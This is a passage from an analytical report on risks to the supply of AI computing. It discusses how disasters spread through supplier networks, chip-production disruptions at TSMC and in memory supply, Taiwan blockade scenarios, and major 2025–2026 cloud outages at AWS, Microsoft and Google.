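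Barrot and Sauvagnat found that a disaster at a firm had no effect on customers that bought from it only in earlier or later years. This suggests that customers lost sales because their current supplier was hit, not because the disaster struck the places where they sold their products. Customers' sales did not rise above normal afterwards, so the sales were lost rather than postponed. For every dollar of sales that suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40. In an article for VoxEU, Barrot and Sauvagnat suggest that the results could plausibly extend to other troubles at a single firm, such as strikes.

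*Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2020) traced how damage from the March 2011 earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident in north-eastern Japan spread through supply chains. The study used a credit agency's records of who bought from whom among 750,237 Japanese firms. It compared sales growth at firms with direct or indirect links to the disaster area with growth at firms further away in the supply network. Growth fell by 3.8 percentage points at firms with suppliers in the disaster area and by 2.8 points at those firms' own customers. It also fell by 3.1 points at firms with customers in the area and by 2.1 points at those firms' suppliers.

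The four prefectures that suffered most produced only 4.6 percent of Japan's output, and their own slowdown could explain a fall of about 0.1 percentage points in national growth. Using a model fitted to the firms' records, Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster reduced growth by 0.47 points in the following year. Without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of Japan, the model gives a reduction of 0.21 points. This suggests that more than half of the damage came through those links, though this estimate depends more on the model than the comparisons between firms do.

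The same model gives a much higher figure for an earthquake in Tokai, a hub of Japanese manufacturing. Carvalho and colleagues estimate a more than 50 percent chance over 30 years that such an earthquake will cut national growth by about half a percentage point, and a more than 10 percent chance that it will cut growth by up to 2.17 points.

The two studies differ on how easily firms replace their inputs. Barrot and Sauvagnat's American results fit a model in which replacement is very hard. Carvalho and colleagues estimate that Japanese firms could replace one supplier's goods with another's slightly more easily than in the Cobb-Douglas case. Differences in how often sales were measured and which suppliers were covered could explain much of the gap. The American study used quarterly sales and found large effects mainly for specialised suppliers, while the Japanese study used annual sales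 and averaged over every kind of supplier. A year gives firms time to find alternatives, and an earlier version of the Japanese study found that firms with trading partners in the disaster area tended to form new links. For an input like EUV lithography, the American results for specialised suppliers are the better guide, although even those suppliers recovered within about a year.

### Backups that fail together

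A second supplier protects a customer only if the two fail at different times. Suppose two cloud providers are each down 0.1 percent of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down for one millionth of the time (0.001 × 0.001), or about 32 seconds a year.

Now suppose that 5 percent of each provider's downtime comes from something that stops both, such as a fault in a network they share. This shared downtime is 0.05 × 0.001 of the year, or about 26 minutes, fifty times as long as before. If q is the fraction of time that each provider is down and β is the shared part of its downtime, both are down together for a fraction

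βq + (1 − β)²q²

of the time. The first term is the shared downtime, and it accounts for nearly all of the total. A third provider with the same exposure would leave the 26 minutes unchanged. Reducing the shared part from 5 percent to 1 percent would cut them to about five.

The 5 percent is only an illustration, and customers will find it hard to estimate the true figure from experience. An average of 26 minutes a year could mean one outage of more than four hours every ten years. A company might use two providers for most of a decade, never see them fail together and conclude that they are independent. It would probably learn more by listing what the providers share, such as power supplies, software and network routes.

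The calculation also assumes that the working provider has enough spare capacity to take over immediately. A backup that works for one small customer would fail if every customer moved to it at once. Suppose three providers each have 100 units of capacity and use 80. If one fails, the other two have to meet 240 units of demand with 200 units of capacity, so one request in six goes unanswered. To cover the loss of one provider, each of the three could use at most two-thirds of its capacity. With only two providers, the limit would be half.

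### Stocks, spare capacity and recovery time

Stored goods can keep a manufacturer running when a supplier stops. A six-week stock of memory chips covers a four-week stoppage, but a twelve-week stoppage leaves the manufacturer without chips for six weeks. Unused accelerator time cannot be stored, so only spare machines elsewhere can cover an outage in a computing service.

Chips still in production can delay a shortage, but unlike a stockpile, they don't shorten it. If a fab stopped for four weeks, shipments of AI chips would continue normally for about 16 weeks, the time the later steps take, and then stop for four. The delay would give buyers time to prepare, but the gap would be shorter only if somebody held a reserve or sped up the later steps.

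The larger an input's share of production costs, the more expensive it is to stockpile. A year's supply of an input that makes up 0.1 percent of a product's cost ties up 0.1 percent of a year's production costs. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounts for about two-thirds of what the leading AI chip designers spend on components, so a year's supply would tie up about two-thirds of a year's component budget. HBM also improves quickly, and much of the stock could be out of date before anyone used it. Cheap inputs whose loss would do far more damage than their price suggests are therefore often the easiest to stockpile.

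After a stoppage, spare capacity determines how long the shortage lasts. A plant that normally runs at 90 percent of capacity and closes for four weeks loses 3.6 weeks of full production. Once it reopens, it can make up a tenth of a week's full production each week, so catching up takes 36 weeks. If it normally ran at 98 percent, catching up would take almost four years. Industries that run expensive factories close to their limit, as chip makers do when demand is high, therefore recover slowly even from short interruptions.

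Repairs also take different amounts of time, and production has to wait for the slowest. In Japan, activity on roads and railways and at ports had largely recovered by late March 2011, within weeks of the earthquake. But electricity remained short well into the summer, and the government ordered large users in two regions to cut their consumption by 15 percent. Industrial output in the four worst-hit prefectures initially fell by more than 40 percent. A year later it was still about 3.5 percent lower than just before the earthquake, although growth in national industrial output had recovered by then.

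In the American disasters, customers' losses peaked three to four quarters after the event, later than their suppliers' losses. Inventories could explain the delay, since a customer can keep producing until its stored parts run out, but Barrot and Sauvagnat did not measure inventories.

### When a large buyer fails

Failures can also spread from buyers to suppliers, as they did to firms with customers in the Japanese disaster area. Barrot and Sauvagnat found that when a disaster hit a supplier that was hard to replace, its customers' other suppliers lost sales too, because a manufacturer that lacks one part needs fewer of the others. Competitors can also depend on each other through the suppliers they share. In December 2008, when General Motors and Chrysler were close to collapse, Ford's chief executive, Alan Mulally, told a Senate committee that their failure would threaten Ford because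 the companies shared 80 percent of their supplier networks.

In AI, *circular financing* ties some buyers and suppliers together even more closely. Cen and colleagues define it as a loop in which one company invests in a second, the second in a third, and the third in the first, and they associate it with attempts to inflate market values. People also use the term for a shorter loop in which a supplier invests in its customer. For example, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and sells it computing. If OpenAI ran out of money, Microsoft would lose sales and much of the value of its stake at the same time.

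Such loops can make demand look stronger than it is. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a model developer, which spends $8 billion of it on the cloud company's machines. The cloud company reports $8 billion in revenue and may order more accelerators to meet the demand, even though no money has yet come from outside the loop.

The case for these deals is that they are ordinary vendor finance, like the loans that car makers offer buyers and equipment makers offer businesses that will need years to earn back the price of a machine. A cloud company that knows its customer well may also judge the risk better than a bank could. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the deals are a trick, but ordinary vendor finance also leaves the seller with bad loans just when its sales are falling. The deals are sound if the developer's own customers eventually pay enough to cover its computing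 bills, so those customers' spending is a better sign of whether the deals are sound than the cloud company's revenue.

Unlike the loss of a fab, the failure of a large AI developer would leave other developers with more computing power to rent. OpenAI was using nearly a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and rented almost all of it. If it closed, its users would lose their service, but other developers could rent the accelerators it had used, probably at lower prices than before. The companies hurt most would be those that had borrowed to build data centres for OpenAI, and the chip and memory makers whose customers suddenly had more accelerators than they needed.

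## What could interrupt the supply of AI chips, and how long would recovery take?

How long a stoppage in chip production lasts depends on what has been lost. A manufacturer can remake scrapped wafers in a few months, but a new fab takes years to build, and only ASML can replace an EUV machine.

### Time to replace each step

ASML delivered its first experimental EUV machines in 2006, but chip makers did not use the technology in volume production until around 2019. A newcomer would know that the method works, but would still need suppliers for mirrors and light sources that few companies can make. If ASML's factory burned down, fabs could keep using the machines they already own, but chip makers would have to give up their planned expansion and would later run short of spare parts.

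Fabs are also slow to replace. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, so replacing a destroyed one would take three to five years. Wei was answering a question about new competitors and had a reason to stress the difficulty, but TSMC's own schedule fits the estimate. TSMC had finished building its second Arizona fab by April 2026 but does not expect volume production there until the second half of 2027.

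TSMC starts each new process in Taiwan, close to its researchers. Its 2-nanometre process, the newest in volume production, runs in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. The 3-nanometre process, one generation older, is due to start in Arizona in 2027 and in Japan in 2028. Samsung and Intel also run leading-edge fabs. But engineers design each chip for one foundry's process, so a customer who switched foundries would have to redo much of the design and retest it, which usually takes more than a year.

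TSMC had 80 days of inventory at the end of March 2026, but that figure is a poor guide to how long customers would keep receiving chips after a disruption. It is the value of TSMC's inventory divided by its daily cost of goods sold, and it includes unfinished wafers. TSMC attributed the latest increase, of six days, to its two newest processes, so much of the inventory was presumably still in production. An earthquake can ruin unfinished wafers, and a blockade would trap them in Taiwan.

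Three companies supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but buyers cannot switch between them at will, because an accelerator designer first tests a memory maker's stacks with its own processor, a step called qualification. Korean newspapers reported in 2025 that even Samsung, which has made memory for decades, had needed about 18 months to get one type of HBM through Nvidia's tests. Memory supply also depends partly on Taiwan. Micron is American but makes most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan, and TSMC's 3-nanometre fabs make some of the base dies, the bottom layer of an HBM stack. A long stoppage at those fabs could hold up memory as well as processors.

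The main alternative to TSMC's advanced packaging is Intel's EMIB, which joins chips through small silicon bridges instead of one large silicon layer. An analyst on TSMC's call noted that some AI chip designers were considering EMIB, and Wei acknowledged that competitors had attractive technology. TSMC has a pilot line for its own next method, CoPoS, and expects production a couple of years later, which is roughly how long a new packaging method takes to reach volume. The company also plans two packaging plants in Arizona, according to Roadshowing, a website that summarises investor calls. Until such plants open, processors made in Arizona generally have to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging, so a fab abroad does not yet remove the dependence on Taiwan.

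### Two earthquakes and a hurricane

A magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck Taiwan on 3 April 2024. TSMC had more than 70 percent of its equipment running again within 10 hours and all of it by the end of the third day, according to TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024). The company scrapped some wafers and lost about 3 billion Taiwan dollars (92 million US dollars) after insurance. It expected to make up most of the lost production within the quarter.

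The earthquake of 21 January 2025 was weaker, at magnitude 6.4, but cost more. TSMC (2025) put the loss at 5.3 billion Taiwan dollars after insurance, which was less than 2 percent of that month's revenue. The German website ComputerBase reported that up to 20,000 wafers could be affected (Tom's Hardware, *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers*). The shaking was strongest at the science park in southern Taiwan, where TSMC makes many of its 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre chips, so the scrapped wafers may have been unusually valuable. TSMC returned to normal production within a few days (TrendForce, *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake*, 2025) and left its outlook for the year unchanged.

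Output barely changed because the earthquakes ruined wafers but caused no structural damage to TSMC's fabs. In 2024 the fabs kept their power, and the EUV machines were undamaged. The chip analyst Hutcheson, in *Taiwan's Earthquake*, credits decades of preparation based on earlier earthquakes. This record is good evidence that TSMC can handle shaking of this strength, but much weaker evidence of how it would recover from an earthquake strong enough to crack a building or break the lithography machines, because it would then have to wait for ASML and builders. TSMC warns investors that it could lose important customers in a prolonged disruption. Lost wafers would also take longer to replace when its leading-edge fabs have as little spare capacity as they had in 2026.

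In September 2024, flooding from Hurricane Helene stopped both companies that mine very pure quartz in Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Manufacturers melt silicon in crucibles made from this quartz, then grow the silicon into crystals and slice them into wafers. The town supplies most of the quartz for these crucibles. Sibelco, the larger company, was restarting about two weeks later, and no chip shortage followed. The storm had done only minor damage to the plants, and customers held stocks of quartz, which is cheap and does not go out of date.

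### Helium and gas during the Iran war

The Iran war of 2026 has caused a much longer interruption. According to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off Qatar's helium, about 30 percent of the world's supply. Chip makers use helium to carry heat away during production. Neon could replace it, but physicist Moses Chan told Marketplace that neon might cost 10,000 times as much.

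Taiwan was badly exposed to the helium shortage because it bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases, a group that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Other governments then made the shortage worse. Russia restricted its helium exports in April (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*), and China temporarily banned its own in July. *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026) interprets the ban as a sign that Beijing did not expect the supply risk to pass quickly.

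Yet chip production seems to have continued. Sophia Hayes, a chemistry professor, told Marketplace in November that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant. This is weak evidence, since she works outside the industry, but deliveries also suggest that plants kept running. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped twice as much TPU computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. Processors leave the fab roughly 16 weeks before the finished chips ship, so those in the third-quarter chips would have left between about March and June, when Qatari helium was already scarce.

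Existing stocks helped chip makers at first. SK Hynix said in March that it had enough helium and a range of suppliers, and TSMC told investors in April that it held a safety stock and bought from several regions. Buyers then found other sources. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) shows from customs data that by July the United States had become those countries' main supplier of helium and other noble gases. Chip makers could probably also outbid many other users, because helium is a small part of a chip's cost. Smaller firms had less flexibility. One of the three suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota manufacturer, restricted its deliveries.

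Wang (2026), in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, warns that the switch to US helium leaves Asian fabs relying on one country again. The US government no longer has a helium stockpile for emergencies, since it completed the sale of its federal helium system to the gas company Messer in 2024. In October 2026, the government added helium to its list of critical materials, which opens more federal financing to producers.

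The war also threatened Taiwan's electricity. The island imports 97 percent of its energy and generates 50.6 percent of its power from natural gas. Its gas stocks in February 2026 would have lasted 11 days, compared with five months for oil, according to official figures in *封鎖啟示錄*, a special report by the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN on a possible blockade. The gas arrives by ship as a very cold liquid, and Taiwan has too few terminals to receive and store much of it.

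Taiwan's power stayed on anyway. TSMC told investors in April that the government had secured gas through at least May. In June the state energy company CPC said that Qatari cargoes could arrive from early September if the strait reopened (Liu, 2026, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*). At the end of July, supply was still stable and the government had brought forward its planning for winter (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*). The shock's effect on Taiwan was mainly financial. Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget* describes a package of 607.6 billion Taiwan dollars, nearly 70 percent of it for energy subsidies and investment.

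Taiwan was able to buy gas from elsewhere at higher prices because ships could still reach it. In a blockade they could not, and Taiwan would have to rely on its 11 days of stored gas. Halving gas-fired generation would make the gas last 22 days, but Taiwan would lose about a quarter of its electricity. Whether the fabs kept running would then depend on which users' power the government cut first.

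### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory became scarce in 2026, without an earthquake or an embargo, because demand from AI grew faster than manufacturers could add capacity. Making HBM also uses DRAM wafers that could otherwise become ordinary memory for phones and PCs. Micron estimates that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. If a company moves 20 percent of its wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, its output of ordinary memory falls by 20 percent. Its total output in gigabytes falls by about 13 percent, because the moved wafers yield only a third as many gigabytes as before.

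Buyers of cheaper electronics bore much of the cost. Wei told analysts in April that higher memory prices had weakened demand for PCs and smartphones, although expensive phones continued to sell well. A fire at a memory plant would have hurt the same buyers, but repairs would eventually have ended the shortage. In this case no plant was damaged, so prices could fall only when new plants opened or demand weakened. Judging by the timetable for other fabs, a plant begun in 2026 would not reach full output before 2029.

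Processors were also in short supply. AI chip designers had been able to get wafers by outbidding phone makers, but fewer phone wafers are left to buy as AI's share of production grows. By early 2026, smartphones accounted for only 26 percent of TSMC's revenue, while high-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators and other large processors, accounted for 61 percent.

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it has reached its target, but it made an exception for 3-nanometre chips. It is building new fabs in three countries and, in the meantime, converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre production. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still expected supply to be very tight through 2027.

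### A blockade or a war over Taiwan

A conflict over Taiwan could cut off supplies of processors, packaging and some memory at once. Bloomberg Economics (2026) modelled two severe cases, a Chinese blockade of the island and a war between China and the United States, but considers both unlikely for now. In its most likely case, tensions rise without a major crisis and world GDP falls by only 0.2 percent.

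| | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions* | | |
| Fall in output of advanced electronics | 60% | 75% outside China |
| Fall in output of other chip-using sectors | 30% | 65% outside China |
| Trade between the US and China | 50% tariffs | none |
| *Loss of GDP in the first year* | | |
| World | 5.3% | 9.6% |
| China | 8.9% | 11% |
| United States | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| Taiwan | 12.5% | 40% (assumed) |

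The war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year. That implies a world GDP of about $110 trillion, so the blockade would cost nearly $6 trillion.

Bloomberg Economics starts from Taiwan's 62 percent share of capacity for the most advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) and 31 percent for less advanced ones. It assumes that factories need chips in fixed proportions, so their output falls in line with the supply of chips. It then uses input-output tables to estimate the losses at other firms, such as metal producers that sell to car makers. For the war, it also assumes that China's chip exports stop and ports in the region close. It calculates the effects of trade barriers and a panic in financial markets separately.

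Fixed proportions are a reasonable assumption for the first few months but probably too pessimistic over a full year, since engineers would have time to redesign products around chips from elsewhere, at least for cars and appliances that use older types of chip. Bloomberg Economics also assumes that each crisis lasts a year, which raises its estimate further, although it thinks a few months more plausible for the war and expects a blockade to end much sooner.

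Several omissions lower the 10.6 trillion dollar estimate. The model leaves out a cut-off of Chinese minerals and magnets, and it may understate a crash in AI shares and the resulting fall in investment. It also assumes that the fighting stays in the region and that nobody uses nuclear weapons. If all production that depends on chips stopped, the loss in a war would exceed 15 percent of world GDP. The estimate therefore depends on one set of assumptions and could be much too high or much too low.

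In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war would cost about 10 trillion dollars. This is similar to the newer estimate but does not independently confirm it, because it came from much the same method, applied to older trade data. The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* cites an older, narrower estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that a year-long blockade would cost chip-using industries about 1.6 trillion dollars.

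Much of the gap between Rhodium's estimate and the newer one comes from which losses each includes. According to Bloomberg Economics, the sectors that use chips directly produce almost 6 trillion dollars of value a year. A fall of 30 to 60 percent in their output would cost roughly 1.8 to 3.5 trillion dollars, not far above Rhodium's estimate. The rest of the newer estimate, which is also nearly 6 trillion, comes from knock-on losses at other firms, trade barriers and financial turmoil.

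AI companies would lose a larger share of their supply than these averages suggest. The 62 percent covers all advanced logic chips, including those from Intel and Samsung, but TSMC makes nearly all accelerators except Huawei's. (The Stimson Center gives Taiwan's share of logic chips at 10 nanometres or below as 92 percent, which matches older data.) TSMC's Arizona plant could continue to make processors, but there would be nowhere to package many of them.

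Recovery time would depend on the condition of the fabs. Bloomberg Economics expects chip stocks to run out within weeks of a blockade and thinks idle but undamaged fabs could need months to resume exports. Missiles, sabotage or a long loss of power could do damage that takes years to repair. If TSMC had to rebuild several fabs at once, Wei's estimate of three to five years might be too short, since all of them would need lithography machines from ASML. The fabs would also need their engineers, who might have fled or refused to work during the fighting.

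### What happens to the chips already installed

Because installed accelerators would keep working, a halt in production would mainly cost AI companies the growth they had planned on. If the world's computing capacity normally multiplies by g each year and no new chips arrive for t years, capacity ends up at the following fraction of its expected level:

1 ÷ gᵗ

If AI computing capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, a six-month halt in chip supply would leave the world with 1 ÷ √2.5, or 63 percent, of the capacity it would otherwise have had by the end of the halt. Epoch AI's figure from November 2026, growth by a factor of 2.6 in a year, gives 62 percent. In both cases, capacity would be six months behind expectations.

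Some chips would also fail. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips from its totals, because accelerators last several years and new deliveries far outnumber retirements. During a halt, no deliveries would offset the losses. The third column of the table assumes, for illustration, that 10 percent of chips fail each year.

| Length of halt | Capacity as a share of its expected level | With 10% of chips failing each year | Capacity to run AI agents |
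|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 79% | 77% | 68% |
| 6 months | 62% | 59% | 47% |
| 12 months | 38% | 35% | 22% |
| 24 months | 15% | 12% | 5% |

The last column leaves out failures and uses a different Epoch AI measure that covers a chip's memory and its links to other chips as well as its arithmetic speed. By that measure, world capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, because newer accelerators are much better at this work. A halt would therefore do more harm to companies that serve agents than the figures for raw computing power suggest. All the columns show the effect of a halt in accelerator deliveries from every supplier, so they slightly overstate the damage from a halt at TSMC alone.

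If a fab stopped but the packaging lines kept running, deliveries would continue for about 16 weeks using chips already in production. A blockade would stop deliveries without that delay, because the packaging lines are in Taiwan too.

After a six-month halt, the shortfall could persist or fade, depending largely on whether construction of new fabs continued. If the halt also delayed construction by six months, as could happen in a war that damaged Taiwan, capacity would stay at 62 percent of its expected level for as long as it kept growing at the old rate. A short export stoppage that left the fabs intact could allow construction to continue and deliveries to resume at the rate originally planned for that date. In that case, only the missed six months of chips would be lost, and capacity would be back to about 85 percent of its expected level a year after deliveries resumed.

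The shortfall would affect users unevenly. Customers who had counted on new chips would bid for time on existing ones, and the richest would outbid the others. Suppose the leading developers had expected to keep the roughly 30 percent of AI computing power that they used at the end of 2025. After a six-month halt, there would be 62 units of capacity instead of the expected 100. If the leading developers paid enough to get their full 30 units, everyone else would have 32 instead of 70. After a year-long halt, everyone else would have only 8.

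In practice, the leading developers could not get that far, because much of the remaining capacity belongs to companies such as Meta that use it themselves, and some of it is in China. But for a few months they could probably keep growing by taking capacity from smaller companies and research groups. Epoch AI expects the leading developers' share to rise within a few years, which would leave them less capacity to take from others and make their growth depend more on the output of new chips.

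## What happens when a large cloud provider fails?

A cloud outage can cut customers off from machines within minutes, even if the machines are undamaged, whereas accelerators already in data centres keep working when chip deliveries stop. Cloud providers publish detailed accounts of their largest failures, so readers can trace how a fault spreads from one service to the next.

### What the zones of a region share

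Each zone in a region has its own power and cooling, so a fire or power cut should stop only one zone. Customers who want protection run copies of their software in two or three zones. A load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among machines, stops sending requests to a zone that no longer responds. Customers can also keep copies in another region, but this costs more, and the copies lag slightly because data have to travel further.

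These precautions protect customers against losing machines, but zones also share software. One control plane may start new machines in all of them. An identity service checks who is making each request. Programs find each other through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. Adding another zone does not help if the identity service fails and healthy machines reject legitimate users, or if DNS fails and programs cannot reach a working database.

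A control-plane failure does little harm to customers who don't need to change their setup while it lasts. A website that runs on 50 machines stays up, but its owner cannot add ten more for the evening peak or replace one that crashes. Customers who planned to start their backup machines only in an emergency are worse off, because they need the control plane to start them.

In December 2021 a disruption hit AWS, Amazon's cloud division, in Northern Virginia. AWS (2021) said that its internal network there hosted monitoring, internal name lookup, authorization and part of the control plane for virtual machines. When such a network has trouble, customers' work can stop and engineers can lose the monitoring they need to find the cause.

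### The AWS outage of October 2025

The outage of 20 October 2025, also in Northern Virginia, began when DNS lookups for the address of DynamoDB failed. Many customers and many other AWS services use this database. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, services of this kind have hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and software updates them automatically as machines are added or removed.

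A program called the Planner regularly draws up a plan that lists the load balancers that should receive requests. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. AWS runs the copies in three different zones so that updates continue if one zone fails. Late on 19 October, Pacific time, two of the copies interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusual delays while applying it.
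2. The Planner went on issuing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the new plan for DynamoDB's main address in the region with its old one.
4. The second Enactor, which was clearing away outdated plans, deleted the old plan. This removed every numerical address for DynamoDB in the region.

This is a *race condition*, a fault that appears only when two processes run in an unlucky order. AWS had added the extra Enactors for safety, but the fault could not have occurred with only one. The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand.

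DynamoDB became unreachable at 11:48 p.m. Engineers identified the cause within 50 minutes and restored the records at 2:25 a.m., and by 2:40 customers could connect again. The database was out for less than three hours, but the whole outage lasted about fourteen and a half.

Most of the delay came from EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. Its control plane holds a lease on every physical server, and each lease expires unless the control plane completes a check every few minutes. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired while the database was unreachable, and EC2 could not start new machines on servers without leases. When DynamoDB came back, the control plane tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. engineers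 began limiting new requests and restarting parts of the control plane, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again.

New machines then started without working network connections, because the system that distributes network settings had a large backlog. Load balancers tested these machines too early, removed them as faulty and put them back when a later test succeeded. These repeated changes overloaded the testing system and triggered automatic failover between zones, which took healthy capacity out of service. Engineers switched off this failover at 9:36 a.m. AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m., which means about four-fifths of the outage came after engineers had repaired the original fault. Some clusters of Redshift, the AWS data-analysis service, stayed unavailable until 4:05 the next morning.

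The outage also affected regions outside Northern Virginia, where some customers could not sign in to the AWS console. Redshift customers everywhere lost one way of logging in for about an hour and a half because a defect made the software look up user groups in Northern Virginia. The support centre switched to another region as planned, but an account data system sent it invalid responses, which locked out legitimate users.

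Virtual machines that were running before the event stayed healthy throughout. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, though updates to and from Northern Virginia arrived late. An AI company with accelerators already running in Northern Virginia could have kept answering requests if its software did not need the failed services, but it could not have added machines in that region.

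The AWS outage disrupted Snapchat, Roblox, Coinbase and Venmo, among others. CIR Magazine's *AWS outage* reports an estimate that the outage affected more than 2,000 large organisations and possibly 70,000 organisations in all. The estimate comes from software that models insurers' exposure to cloud failures, not from a count of companies that reported trouble. Amazon acknowledged that the outage also affected Amazon.com, its subsidiaries and AWS customer support.

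### Microsoft's email outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes. Microsoft's *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026) puts the outage at 23 hours and 50 minutes, with effects that varied by region and time of day. News reports often put it at more than 24 hours. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, Microsoft waited until 14 November to declare the incident resolved because it was still clearing delayed email.

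The fault was in gateways, the servers that receive users' requests and pass them to Microsoft 365 services. In July, Microsoft had begun installing a software fix that contained a hidden defect on these servers. Under certain loads, the defect made processes on a server wait for each other until the server stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had run its load tests mostly on less powerful ones. Microsoft introduced the fix gradually and watched for problems, but none appeared for more than three months.

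Three things then raised the load on each server. Fifteen hours before the outage, the video-meeting service Teams switched automatically from a second gateway system to the one that Exchange Online uses. Nearly 14 percent of the servers in that system were already out of service, and American traffic was reaching its daily peak. The preliminary report attributed the reduced capacity to an unrelated issue, but the final version, Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), attributes it to planned maintenance. Some press and insurance reports mention a network capacity upgrade instead, which matches neither explanation.

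When servers stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic system sent their users to others, as it does every day. If a fraction f of the servers has failed and the rest share all the traffic, each carries

1 ÷ (1 − f)

times its normal load. With 14 percent of servers missing, the load on the others is 1.16 times normal. With half missing it is twice normal, and with 80 percent missing it is five times normal. Each failure therefore made the next more likely, and in less than two hours more than 80 percent of the servers had stopped responding. Microsoft divides its gateways into partitions that should have confined the failure, but a separate fault allowed it to spread worldwide.

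When servers restarted, the waiting traffic immediately made them fail again. Microsoft's automatic recovery was not designed for such a broad failure, and its usual methods for undoing a recent change could not quickly remove a defect that was months old. Engineers had to take large groups of servers out of service, repair the software and slowly bring the servers back.

The second gateway system limited the damage. Teams, SharePoint and several other services moved to it, and Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage. Exchange Online was too large to move. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) reports that Microsoft eventually delivered all the delayed business email, but that some messages to long-inactive consumer mailboxes bounced. The outage also delayed a security feature that removes malicious messages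 after delivery, so attachments and links were a risk.

The trade magazine CRN lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations affected (Haranas, 2026, in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*). The main failure was in email, so this is not evidence that their AI models stopped working. The effect on AI was clearer at Microsoft, where parts of the Copilot assistant failed because they depend on Exchange Online.

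### The London power failure

Google's failure in London on 20 October 2026 began with equipment whose faults a zone is supposed to contain. The data centre had two power feeds, batteries that could last about five minutes, and diesel generators. Google Cloud (2026) explains why these did not prevent the failure.

Technicians had opened a switch on the second feed to make repairs, so the building was running on the first. At 6:53 a.m. a fault in an underground cable cut the first feed. The second feed was still live up to the open switch, and the generator controllers' voltage sensors were on the live side. The controllers therefore detected normal voltage and did not start the generators. Google had a standby controller, but it ran the same logic and read the same sensors, so this was a common-cause failure within the backup system.

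The batteries ran out at 7:00. Staff switched to a standby supply, and the data halls had power again by 8:20, but the main disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes. The sudden power loss had interrupted a very large number of storage devices, and engineers kept customers' machines offline until they had checked the data.

Google expected to lose services that existed only in that zone, but it did not expect trouble in the other two. Customers' workloads moved there so quickly that they used up the available capacity, and some control-plane requests waited for replies from machines without power. As the earlier calculation showed, three equal zones can absorb the loss of one only if each uses no more than two-thirds of its capacity. Some customers who had paid for a backup in another zone found that it could not start.

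Some backups also failed or started late for reasons other than a lack of capacity. Apigee X, which manages companies' APIs, keeps three copies of its data and needs at least two to run. A scheduling error had put two copies in the zone that lost power, so the service failed in some clusters even though the third copy survived. AlloyDB, a database, took up to 95 minutes to begin switching some customers to their backups because notice of the failure came late. An earlier version of Google's account, dated 27 October, also listed Vertex AI Prediction, which runs customers' AI models, among the products with problems outside the zone.

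Google found no effects outside the London region. Within the region, Bigtable databases with copies in several zones switched over automatically, and the data-processing service Dataflow sent new batch jobs to other zones within about a minute. According to Haranas, the businesses affected included Royal Mail, HSBC, Lloyds Bank and Revolut. If only one of these banks had been in trouble, its customers could have used another.

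### Drone strikes on AWS data centres

In March 2026, at the start of the Iran war, drones hit several AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage and disrupted power, and water from fire suppression did further damage in some places. More drone activity disrupted AWS infrastructure in the region a few weeks later.

Separate zones protect well against a fire or a faulty generator, because such accidents rarely happen in two places on the same day, but an attacker can target several zones at once. Zones in one region must also be close enough to exchange data quickly, so the same drones can usually reach all of them. Even a backup in another country may not have been far enough away, since the Emirates and Bahrain were both under attack.

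AWS's other regions were out of danger, and Haranas reports that customers had to move their workloads to other Amazon data centres. Customers who already had an up-to-date copy of their data abroad needed to start machines there and redirect users to them. Other customers first had to copy their data out, which is possible only while the damaged site still has power and a network connection. They also needed spare machines at the destination, and some would have needed legal permission to store their data in another country.

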